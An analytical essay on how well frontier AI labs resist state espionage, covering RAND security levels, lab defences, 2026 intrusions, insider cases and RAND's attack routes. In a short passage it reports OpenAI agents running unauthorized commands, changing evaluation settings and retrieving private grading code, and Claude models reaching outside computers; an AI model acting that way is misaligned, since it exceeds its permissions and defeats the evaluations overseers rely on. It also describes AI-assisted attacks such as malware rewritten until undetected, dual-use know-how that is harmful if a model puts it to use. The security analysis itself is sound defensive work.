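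AI could also help labs more than it helps spies. A lab can use its newest model to search its own systems for flaws before anyone else has the model, and many of those systems are newer than the government's. But even official defenders have had uneven access to such models. In April 2026 the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos while CISA, the agency that helps protect American banks and power plants, was not, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). And an attacker may not need Mythos. In a letter to the government quoted by KIRO 7, more than 100 security experts and executives said the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks".

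Better AI would do less to stop someone like Fuchs, who had permission to know what he gave away.

### Secrets that lasted

Governments have also kept some very valuable secrets for a long time. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the centre of British codebreaking, at its peak during the Second World War. Germany never realised that Britain was reading its Enigma messages on a large scale, and the British public learned about it only in 1974. But Bletchley's security failed to stop John Cairncross, a Soviet spy who worked there, from passing decrypted messages to the Soviet Union, then Britain's ally.

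Two cases from cryptography are closer to an AI lab's position because the secrets were ideas short enough to explain in a conversation. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ did not reveal the work until 1997, and no evidence has emerged that another state stole it. But American academics published the same ideas independently in 1976 and 1977, so GCHQ had them to itself for only a few years.

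IBM's researchers knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers. They designed a US encryption standard to resist it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Two Israeli researchers published it around 1990, and IBM confirmed in 1994 that it had already known. A private company can therefore keep a short technical secret for some 16 years, at least if few people know it and they have little reason to leave or talk. This is harder for a frontier lab because it has far more researchers and rivals keep trying to hire them.

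### What an imperfect defence is still worth

Even if a state will eventually get in, a lab benefits from delaying it. Rosen and Covino put Chinese AI seven to eight months behind. If a rival could build an equally good model in eight months, a defence that held for a year would make stealing that model nearly pointless. Unlike IBM, which needed its secret to last for years, a lab may need to protect each model only until the next one replaces it. The argument fails if the lead grows, or if one stolen model could automate research and speed up all later work.

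A stronger defence also forces the attacker to spend more. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. A billion-dollar OC5 operation would cost more than a quarter of that, although a state would probably spread the spending over several years. Even the top cyber powers can mount only a handful of OC5 operations, so SL4 is worth building even if the pessimists are right about SL5. A lab at SL4 would still be vulnerable to a state that wanted its model above almost everything else, but it could stop most other states.

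A leading state would probably keep a stolen model to itself, but a criminal gang might sell it to anyone. Keeping the number of successful thieves small is therefore useful even when it can't be zero.

Detection can limit a theft that the defender failed to prevent. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at the State Department and other organisations. An alert the department had written for unusual mailbox access exposed the intruders after several weeks. They had already taken about 60,000 of its messages, but Microsoft could then shut them out. An alert in the middle of a slow transfer of model weights could keep the thief from getting most of the file. It would come too late to protect a training method that fits in one email, though it could still stop the same spy from taking the next one.

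Compartments limit what any one spy can take. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose cryptographic barriers that would confine even a planted employee to a single area of research. At ISL5, nobody would work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. A partial leak can still do serious harm, because a fraction of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities, and one important idea may be useful on its own.

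Strict compartments also make it harder to combine ideas from different areas, a problem the Manhattan Project faced. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, thought the scientists there would solve problems faster if they could discuss their work more freely, and he persuaded Groves to let them. Fuchs was one of those scientists, and by June 1945 he knew enough to describe the whole bomb.

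## How well the labs are defended today, measured against defence practice

No lab has yet built the kind of defence that the pessimists expect to fail. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level RAND designed to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Reuters summarised the report but could not verify it (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, The Jerusalem Post).

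### How far to trust the ratings

Other outlets soon repeated the rating, including ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), but they relied on the same newspaper story, so they add no evidence. Mehta's summary also changed "at or just below SL3" to "below SL3" for both companies. The difference matters beyond state espionage, because a lab below SL3 might not stop a well-organised criminal gang.

Only Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied security at both companies, has put her name to a rating. According to Faisal, she told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Her judgement deserves more weight than an anonymous leak, but she also argues publicly for a larger government role in lab security, and she doesn't say in the quoted remarks which measures the companies lack.

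Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments. It said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. If so, RAND presumably had to rely on published policies and on what people told it. An assessor without internal access can miss defences that the company keeps secret, as well as flaws that the company doesn't know about, such as the login error that let three researchers into OpenAI's code in July 2026. Anthropic's objection makes the rating less certain, but it gives no reason to think the true level is higher.

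Anthropic's own documents are better evidence for part of Rosen's claim. Anthropic leaves insiders with access to the weights out of scope, so it does not claim to meet one of SL3's requirements, regardless of what RAND could see. OpenAI's policy names no attackers, so the company's rating depends more on the two anonymous sources.

Earlier estimates fall in the same range. Jeffrey Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a more recent essay, calls the security of frontier companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3. If both are right, the labs have moved up by perhaps half a level in almost three years. But these are informal judgements by different people, who may have talked to the same insiders. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies, is not much help here because security was not one of the six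 areas graded in its 2025 editions.

The Financial Times story covers only two companies, and Google has been defending itself against state hackers for longer than either. In January 2010 it disclosed that hackers in China had broken in and stolen some of its intellectual property, and it later rebuilt its internal network so that being inside the office no longer gave a device special access. Google DeepMind may be better protected as a result, though this is a guess.

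All these ratings also use RAND's scale for protecting model weights. RAND has a newer, separate scale for algorithmic insights, and a lab could do reasonably well on weights but badly on insights.

### What the labs have put in place

Anthropic and OpenAI both moved many engineers to security work in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a push that began in early April, when its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was now capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), an article by the Chinese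 business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), reports similar remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He said OpenAI had at one point put about a quarter of its production engineers on defence, and that they had found and fixed some serious problems.

Security head counts show how much effort a lab makes, but that effort can be misdirected. The specific security measures a lab uses are a better guide to how well it is defended, though nearly everything known about them comes from the labs or people close to them.

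**Outgoing data.** Anthropic now sets its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This restricts where data can go, adding to the bandwidth controls introduced in 2025, which limit how fast it can leave. Software planted by an intruder usually has to contact a computer the intruder controls to receive orders and send back files. Under a default block, it can reach only destinations the company has approved. The intruder then has to hide the theft in approved traffic, which is harder but far from impossible, because a machine that serves customers must send them answers. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted a similar rule and kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection.

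A default block is one of the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, so even a machine shop that makes aircraft parts from controlled drawings is supposed to have one. Anthropic doesn't say in its list what the rule on its clusters was before 2026.

**Access to weights.** When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it said that access to model weights required authorisation from two people. Under that rule, one stolen password or one bribed engineer isn't enough to gain access. The protection depends on the second person checking requests carefully, and someone who approves dozens of routine requests a week may stop reading them. In 2026 Anthropic also cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Standing access stays on even when the holder doesn't need it, so a thief who steals such an account can use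 it at any time. Anthropic hasn't said how many of these accounts remain, though an outsider would learn more from that number than from anything else on the list.

**Movement inside the network.** Anthropic's internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate. Without this check, an intruder who controls one machine can often request data from the next one. The company has also retired old shared services and expanded its monitoring of individual machines to detect unexpected behaviour as it happens.

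**Offices.** OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and keeps private meeting rooms apart from those open to visitors, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of another Financial Times report. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These arrangements stop a curious colleague or a visitor from reading a whiteboard, but they would do little against a listening device. Constantin mentions "a bug in an OpenAI meeting room" among the cases that have alarmed Silicon Valley.

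**Staff.** Anthropic says it vets its personnel strictly and monitors for insider risk, and it has recruited people from the US intelligence community to watch for threats among its employees. It told investors in its stock market filing that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure employees. The filing is fairly good evidence that the problem is real, because a company that misleads investors about its risks can face lawsuits, though companies also tend to list every risk they can think of.

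**Experienced hires.** OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Former officers know how a foreign service picks a target and approaches an employee, which a career in corporate IT seldom teaches. But they lose their legal powers when they leave government. Mahairas can no longer get a court order for a suspect's bank records or ask the NSA what it has intercepted. Board members and advisers also don't run daily operations.

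### What intruders have reached

Several intrusions and attempted intrusions, two of them by friendly testers, give some idea of how well the defences work, which a published list of them can't show.

Yicai's article gives the most detailed account of the break-in at OpenAI by Hacktron, the small security firm. The break-in took place in July 2026, as part of OpenAI's bug bounty programme, and became public in September. On 25 July the three researchers found a weakness in Discourse, the third-party software that runs OpenAI's community forum. They tried and failed to exploit it with a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers to vetted security researchers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had produced a working exploit.

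The researchers could now collect login tokens, which show that a user has already signed in. Some belonged to OpenAI employees and also worked on other OpenAI systems. Through one employee's ChatGPT account, the researchers reached the company's main internal code repository, which contains a lot of code related to its algorithms. They read some files, proposed one code change to prove they had access, and stopped. The whole operation took less than 72 hours. OpenAI paid them $6,500.

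That repository contains no model weights, according to people familiar with OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said its review found that the researchers had made the code change and read a limited amount of private code and related records, but had not gained wholesale access to its internal code. This is reassuring about what the researchers did, but a spy would not have stopped there and reported the access. The account in 第一财经 mentions no alarm that might have interrupted the researchers. They also needed two separate mistakes, the flaw in the forum software and an error in OpenAI's single sign-on configuration, so a single well-placed check could have stopped them.

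A case involving Anthropic followed in October. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that Cathedral, a security startup, had used AI agents to find paths into the company's sales, human resources and IT systems. The agents got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). According to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026), they reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and workplace messages on Slack. Anthropic said they did not reach its source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

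The company did detect the intruders, which many victims of espionage never do. But they got in through an outside product, months after the company had mostly finished its hardening campaign. The stolen pay records could help a foreign service choose whom to recruit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called this the scariest hack of the period because Anthropic and OpenAI both do most of their work on Slack.

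Closing the access on the same day would also not have stopped every kind of theft. If the agents had reached weights on a fast, unrestricted connection, a thief could have copied them before the end of the working day. With a limit of 1 megabit per second and a response within a day, the thief would have copied less than 1 per cent of a 2-terabyte file. Neither the limit nor a same-day response does much to protect a research memo on Slack.

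The earliest of these breaches was a real attack in early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, and Woollacott covered it in *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The Times reported that the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

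They may have been right to rule out a foreign intelligence service, but a company is poorly placed to make that judgement, because such a service has every reason to look like a lone hacker. The FBI had no chance to check. A defence contractor that suffered the same breach on a network with controlled unclassified information would have had to report it within 72 hours.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* considers a recent cluster of incidents at Anthropic more worrying than OpenAI's 2023 breach. In 2026, outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. Such access gives outsiders the model's answers but not its weights, and the company can cut it off. Still, Anthropic had chosen carefully who could use the model, and one contractor's access was enough to get around that decision. A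 state could have used the same access, while it lasted, to look for flaws in other countries' systems.

The labs have had successes too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal or group that had robbed hotel booking and financial companies before turning to the AI industry. The attacker tricked one AI vendor's automated testing system into giving up its keys to several companies' models. A follow-up campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, seeking access to an unreleased Claude model. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. The only keys stolen belonged to customers, and Anthropic's own systems were never breached.

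That is what a lab near SL3 should achieve against a criminal, but it is weaker evidence of how a lab would fare against a state. Anthropic could watch this operation because the attacker used Claude to run it. A capable intelligence service could run its own models, or copies of published ones, where no American company would see the traffic.

In July 2026, according to OpenAI, five of its own AI agents ran unauthorized commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

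In the few break-ins by people, no intruder is known to have taken a frontier model's weights. But intruders did reach OpenAI's repository and both companies' internal messages, where employees write down how they build models. The labs protect the weights most strongly, while their methods are on systems that hundreds or thousands of employees use every day. This is understandable, since RAND's 2024 report recommended starting with the weights. However, the SL3 rating probably overstates how well the labs protect their algorithms.

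Outside products and companies also recur in these incidents. The OpenAI breach came through Discourse, and the Anthropic breach came through third-party software. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, Claude models got into other organisations' computers after an outside evaluator's environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic admitted that its security hardening in the spring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

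### Whether SL3 still means what it did in 2024

RAND designed SL3 to defend against ten experienced professionals working for several months. Hacktron reached the source code of one of the world's leading labs in a few days, with three people and ordinary subscriptions to AI services.

Other attackers have gained in the same way. Anthropic's September report describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, at least two of them undergraduates, who set AI agents to search network equipment around the clock for unknown flaws, or zero-days. One search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. If students can find zero-days in bulk, the two layers of defence that RAND asks for at SL3 may be too few to stop even some criminals.

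The same report describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI to check whether security products detected its malware. When they did, AI agents rewrote the malware and retested it until nothing detected it. Defences that look for known malicious programs are much less useful against this. Monitoring for unusual behaviour should work better, because a thief still has to access the weights and move them elsewhere, however often the malware changes. Anthropic says it has expanded this kind of monitoring.

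So "at SL3" can now mean either that a lab has the measures on RAND's list or that it can stop the attackers RAND designed the list for, and having the measures no longer guarantees being able to stop those attackers. Defenders have better tools as well. Anthropic uses its models to probe its own isolated test systems for weaknesses, and Hacktron's work led Discourse to repair its forum software and OpenAI to restrict what the forum's login tokens could access. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders have gained more, and a rating based on a 2024 checklist doesn't measure this.

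Government networks face the same attackers. The Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post also summarises a New York Times report that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including networks used by the CIA and FBI. The tool can automate attacks and hit many organisations in quick succession. The headline describes the systems as classified, but the text describes them only as "sensitive". China has denied such accusations in the past. If the report is right, following government standards does not guarantee that a network will keep Chinese hackers out, although the report doesn't say which standards the breached networks met.

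### Labs beside cleared defence contractors

Cleared contractors run at least two kinds of network. They do classified work on isolated systems that the government has approved, and keep everything else, including a good deal of sensitive technical data, on a business network connected to the internet. The contractor column below shows what the rules require, mostly for classified work, and contractors can fall short of those requirements in practice.

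| Area | Frontier labs | Cleared defence contractors | Unknown about the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Private background checks; insider-risk teams, some with former intelligence officers | Government investigation; citizenship, with rare exceptions; continuous checks of official records; duty to report foreign contacts | How many employees can reach weights or key methods; how deep the checks go |
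| Buildings | Turnstiles and closed project areas; a closed building at Meta | Approved areas for classified work, with alarms and guards; soundproof rooms for intelligence material, shielded where needed | Whether any lab has rooms that block sound and radio signals |
| Networks | Mostly connected to the internet; blocked or limited outgoing traffic around weights at Anthropic | Classified systems separate from the internet; a business network for other work | Whether any lab keeps its best weights behind an air gap |
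| Suppliers | Outside software for forums, chat and business systems; outside evaluators and contractors | Subcontractors need their own clearance for classified work; looser rules for the rest | How closely labs inspect chips, servers and data centre operators |
| Compartmentalisation | Closed projects, but code and chat systems that much of the company shares | Need to know; lists of named people in special access programmes | How many people can see a complete training method |
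| Outside inspection | Paid testers and reward programmes; at Anthropic, a yearly check of procedures | Inspection by a government agency that can take away the clearance | What US agencies have tested at the labs, and what they found |

All the information in the labs' column comes from a few companies that chose to talk, or from people close to them. xAI, for example, may be much better or much worse than the column suggests. Companies also deliberately withhold some of the information in the "unknown" column, because publishing the number of people with access to a lab's weights would tell a spy how many people they could target.

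### Which differences help a state most

The gaps in this table are mostly tolerable when the attacker is a criminal gang, which rarely plants an employee for years or bugs a meeting room and can usually find an easier victim. Against a state, the gap in personnel security probably matters most. However well a lab secures its network, some employees must be able to work with the weights and many more must know the methods. The government can vet a defence contractor's employees against records that a private employer can't see, and can prosecute them under espionage laws if they betray classified secrets. If a foreign service gives an applicant a false history that holds up in public sources, a lab's investigators may have no way to detect it.

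Monitoring can make up for some of this. A lab sees much more of an employee's digital activity than a government investigator does, and it could notice an engineer starting to read about projects unrelated to the job. But it can't see whom that engineer meets on holiday. An employee with a security clearance, by contrast, risks legal penalties as well as dismissal for hiding foreign contacts.

A lab's public systems are also exposed to the internet, so an attacker anywhere can try them at any hour with almost no risk of arrest, as Hacktron and Cathedral could have done if they had been hostile. To attack an isolated classified system, a state usually needs someone or something on the inside. That takes longer and exposes its agents, so an intelligence service can do it for fewer targets. A lab that serves customers over the internet can't isolate everything, but it could isolate its unreleased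 models and most sensitive research. OpenAI's offline computers, if the 2025 report was accurate, may be a step in that direction.

Outside inspection also matters because the agency that inspects defence contractors is a counterintelligence service. It collects contractors' reports of suspicious contacts and can see when the same foreign company has approached several of them, while a lab's own security team sees only the attempts on that lab. The inspectors themselves are often unimaginative, and much of what they check is paperwork. The labs' paid testers are inventive, and the Hacktron and Cathedral cases show they find things that internal teams miss. But they can't legally try what a spy service would, and no one can compel a lab to fix what they find.

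Supplier risks matter less than these, though the 2026 record makes them look worse for the labs. Testers got into both companies through outside software, but they are not known to have reached the weights from there in either case. Tampered hardware would be more serious, and it is also the area with the least public information. The lack of soundproof and shielded rooms probably matters least at the moment, because a state doesn't need to read the faint signals from a monitor while it can get into a chat system from abroad. It would matter more if the labs closed the easier routes.

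Loose compartments make all the other weaknesses worse. OpenAI's researchers need shared code, but a single employee's account was so useful to Hacktron because it gave access to a repository with code from many parts of the company. Inside a special access programme, a stolen account should expose only one person's share of the work, and the intruder would have to start again to get the next person's.

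### Where a lab may be ahead of an ordinary contractor

The average defence supplier is much less secure than the term "cleared contractor" suggests. In 2017, Australian officials revealed that a hacker had taken about 30 gigabytes of data, some of it about the F-35 fighter, from a subcontractor with around 50 employees. One person ran all the firm's IT, and some of its internet-facing services still had default passwords. In early 2018, Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes from a US Navy contractor, including plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile. The data were highly sensitive but were on the contractor's unclassified network.

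No frontier lab is likely to be that badly run. Anthropic can reassign 150 engineers to security and stop other work while they do it. Its two-person rule for weights goes beyond SP 800-171, the standard that governs most suppliers with sensitive unclassified data. The labs pay outsiders to find weaknesses in their defences, while many small suppliers have trouble meeting the basic requirements and doubt their own scores. The labs can also use their unreleased models for defence. A well-run lab is probably better protected against hacking over the internet than an ordinary supplier's business network, and may be much better protected.

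The labs compare less well with the largest contractors. Lockheed Martin has been a target of foreign intelligence for decades. In 2011 its security staff published a method for tracing an intrusion step by step and stopping it at any stage, which much of the security industry then adopted. A company like that has skilled network defenders as well as the government's vetting, inspections and classified warnings. It also has experience of long campaigns by foreign intelligence services, whereas Anthropic's security team had two part-time members as recently as 2022.

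## How a state could steal AI algorithms, and what the known cases show

The people who broke into OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 reached code, chat messages and meeting notes. A spy who wanted a lab's methods would look in the same places and would also approach employees. RAND's report on algorithmic insights is the most detailed public study of how such a theft could happen. There are now a few real cases to compare it with, though only one has ended in a verdict.

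### How RAND reached its findings

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues relied mainly on 20 experts. Ten met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and the other ten took part separately in their own time. The experts judged which attacks each grade of attacker, from OC1 to OC5, could carry out, and how well each proposed level of defence would stop them. RAND compared the two sets of answers and adjusted the levels that were too weak or needlessly strict. It also interviewed eight experts, searched the literature and asked for comments from people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading labs set up.

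According to the report's methods chapter, the experts gave yes-or-no answers, which RAND combined into scores on a five-point scale. A high score would mean that most of them thought an attack was possible, not that they expected it to work most of the time. The panel had four security engineers, four security leaders, three specialists in human intelligence (spying through people) and three in hardware, but only one AI researcher and one expert in AI safety. Such a group knows more about how organisations lose secrets than about how much a given restriction would slow research.

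### The routes to an insight

RAND lists 44 attack vectors, or ways to obtain an algorithmic insight, in nine categories. Of these, 38 come from its 2024 report on model weights and six are new.

| Category | Routes | New for insights | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | 0 | Software flaws, known and unknown |
| Stolen or exposed credentials | 3 | 0 | Logins that belong to real users |
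| Undermining access controls | 2 | 0 | Flaws in the login system itself |
| Going round access controls | 2 | 0 | Badly configured systems and stray copies |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 1 | Flaws in AI software, and AI tools that leak what they know |
| Human intelligence | 7 | 2 | Bribery, extortion, seduction, planted applicants, former staff |
| Access to networks, devices and signals | 9 | 2 | Surveillance, wiretaps, stray emissions, attacks on isolated networks |
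| Physical access | 9 | 1 | Anything from a glance at a screen to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 4 | 0 | Vendors, equipment and other people's code |

Five of the six additions exist because people can talk about an insight or display it on a screen. They are former employees, elicitation (drawing a secret out in conversation), surveillance from outside a building, surveillance inside it, and reading over someone's shoulder. The sixth is tampering with training data so that the finished model later reveals insights. A glimpse of a screen may be enough to steal an idea, but it is at most a small step in the much longer operation of stealing a file of weights.

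RAND says the experts agreed overwhelmingly that human intelligence was their chief concern. Much of this risk comes from employees who don't mean to betray their lab. They can give away a method in a conference talk or over dinner with a friend from another lab, and many AI researchers come from an academic culture that rewards openness. An intelligence service that only steers such conversations is unlikely to be exposed, because the employee may never realise that anything happened.

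Even OC1, a lone amateur with $1,000, can exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, social engineering (tricking staff), former employees and tampered open-source software. These routes work mainly because the defender has made a mistake. Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, for example, depended on a flaw in outside software and an error in the login configuration. States use these routes too, and have good reason to try them before using up a valuable zero-day or risking an agent. Fixing basic lapses would therefore make a lab harder for both amateurs and states to break into, though it would not stop a state. By contrast, the experts thought most amateurs could not tamper with hardware before delivery, because that takes physical access or contacts in manufacturing.

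Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found growing concern at the labs about their own AI tools. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might answer an employee's question with material from a project that the employee is not allowed to see. This can happen without an attack if the lab gives the assistant wider access than its users have, which is tempting because it makes the assistant more useful.

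### What makes one insight harder to guard than another

RAND names four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size, how many people need it, where it exists, and whether outsiders can detect it.

A large algorithmic secret can be harder to steal unnoticed than a small one, but give a spy more people to recruit because more people have access to it. For example, six researchers might know a one-sentence rule about training data, while 300 engineers maintain a 50,000-line system that makes models cheaper to run. Any of the six could carry the rule out in their head, and monitoring software would not detect it. None of the 300 could memorise the system, so a thief would have to copy files, which the lab has some chance of catching. But a spy would have 300 potential recruits for stealing the system and only six for stealing the rule.

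Where an insight is held determines which kinds of spying can reach it. A training recipe is usually in several places, so a hacker, a burglar and someone who wins an employee's trust could each get it. A lab gains very little by locking down the code if a document describing the recipe is still in a shared folder. For this reason, RAND did not match particular controls to particular kinds of insight.

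Some insights become visible as soon as a lab sells a product that uses them. RAND's example is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI previewed its first one in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival, R1, about four months later. Customers could see that the approach worked, so competitors knew what to aim for even though OpenAI hid the details. A subtle training trick may leave no outward sign, which makes it easier to keep secret but also means the owner can't tell from a rival's products that it was stolen.

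The most valuable insights aren't always the easiest to defend. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which Google published in 2017, is simple enough to explain in a conversation. RAND therefore doubts that a lab can focus on protecting a few of its most valuable insights and guard the rest less closely, as it can to some extent with weights.

Weights are also easier to protect than insights because a lab can keep them only on servers and off laptops. RAND already expects this at SL2, and it rules out a whole family of attacks. Labs cannot confine insights in the same way, because researchers have to read, discuss and remember them. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them, so a lab that wants to protect its insights has to secure its weights and take further measures to protect the insights themselves.

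### Compartments, from good manners to separate sites

RAND makes compartmentalisation stricter at each insight security level (ISL) above ISL1. Its example is an invented lab whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen, who works on training data in another team, needs to know how the savings depend on the mix of data.

At ISL1, she logs in and reads the whole recipe. The connection is encrypted and the system records her access, but any employee with a valid login, or anyone who stole one, could do the same. RAND labels this stage "Current Best Practice". The shared repository that Hacktron reached through one OpenAI employee's account looks much like this stage, although labs do restrict access to some projects.

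ISL2 relies on managers to share only what people need. When Dr Chen needs something from the training team, she asks her manager, who asks the head of that team. The head sends a summary of only what Dr Chen needs. A thief with her account would now get only her own team's work and that summary. The level also includes better-managed devices, security training and proper exit procedures, none of which is unusual. RAND considers it good value for any organisation with research to protect.

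ISL3 formalises the habit by giving each sensitive project a codeword, its own nondisclosure agreement and a list of authorised people, which software enforces. Someone on the training project writes a cleaned-up summary for Dr Chen and sends it through a monitored channel. The channel logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between those two projects. Employees can't use personal devices or plug in storage, and the lab watches for unusual behaviour. An insider who tried to collect ideas from many projects would leave a record of requests.

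At ISL4 each project has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controlled every server on Dr Chen's project would still learn nothing about the recipe from them. Two people must approve her request, and her copy of the summary carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. The lab also starts to require employees to report certain relationships, and it restricts their foreign travel. It makes them take holidays, partly because a colleague who covers for someone may notice what that person was hiding.

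Under ISL5, the two projects are in separate, shielded buildings, and Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators who aren't cleared to read the technical content pass on her question, a security officer checks the reply, and two people carry it to her by hand. The most sensitive projects share no staff and buy their equipment through different suppliers, and some employees may have to live on site. The last two levels would change a lab's daily work, and RAND thinks labs might need government help to implement them.

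RAND writes that by this stage a state would have to mount a separate operation against each compartment. That is probably right for ordinary researchers, but the example leaves two gaps. First, someone has to decide how much to put in the summary, and if an idea fits in a sentence, a useful summary may reveal most of it. Second, a lab's leaders need to know about the recipe, the data and the next model together to decide what to build, so a spy would gain more from access to the rooms where they talk than to any single project.

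### What the cases at AI and technology companies establish

In the autumn of 2026, investigators and journalists described several cases that resemble RAND's categories. They differ greatly in how much anyone has proved.

| Case | Established | Alleged or unknown | State direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | A jury convicted him of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China | Whether China used the material | Not needed for the verdict |
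| Recording device, OpenAI | Staff found it in an executive meeting room | Who planted it, and for whom | No such charge |
| Nvidia affair | The chief executive had a relationship with an executive at a customer; smugglers took Nvidia chips to China | Her contact with a Chinese spy agency; any loss of secrets | Not shown publicly |
| Stalking of Palantir staff | A grand jury indicted a Russian | That he followed and spied on employees | The FBI says Russia directed him |
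| False identities, Anthropic | Anthropic told investors that such people had applied | Who they were, and whether any got in | Anthropic named no state |

**The Google conviction.** On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco found former Google software engineer Linwei Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that the jury took three hours. Ding had removed more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023, and prosecutors said he put them in his personal cloud account. The maximum sentence is 15 years for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing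 AI secrets*.

The pages mostly described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. This information would have helped someone build the machines, and some of it falls within RAND's definition of an insight, but it was neither a model's weights nor the recipe for training one.

To prove economic espionage under US law, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, but not that the government asked for it. Ding planned to use the documents for a start-up in China, and his indictment described an application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai. A state that rewards people for bringing technology home may obtain it without running an agent. In RAND's terms, Ding was an OC3 insider, yet Google, one of the world's richest technology companies, failed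 to stop him for about a year. According to the indictment, Google found the early uploads only around the end of 2023, when it reviewed his past network activity.

**The device at OpenAI.** On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that someone had installed the device about two days earlier and hidden it with toilet paper, and that its contents were encrypted. Cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to use the room or attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

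Prosecutors charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken communications, an offence they can prove without showing that any foreign state was involved. They presented evidence of a foreign link when they argued against releasing him. They cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, and the judge ordered him held as a flight risk (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). They also alleged that a Saudi military official had bought the business-class tickets on which his wife and infant son left for Saudi Arabia that October (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). By 25 November he was out on bond, and his lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

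The tickets suggest state involvement more strongly than the royal connection does, because the royal family has thousands of members. Saudi Arabia has also recruited inside an American technology company before. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as a Saudi agent after he passed on information about users. This history makes state involvement at OpenAI plausible, but a rival company or a private buyer would also want to hear those meetings. Alfozan has not been convicted of anything.

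Meetings in that room often covered unpublished research and technical progress, which makes it the kind of place where a compartmentalised lab is weakest. Regular searches and a door that kept out unauthorised people would have helped, but soundproof walls would not, because the recorder was inside the room. OpenAI found the device within days, and it is not publicly known whether anyone heard a recording before then.

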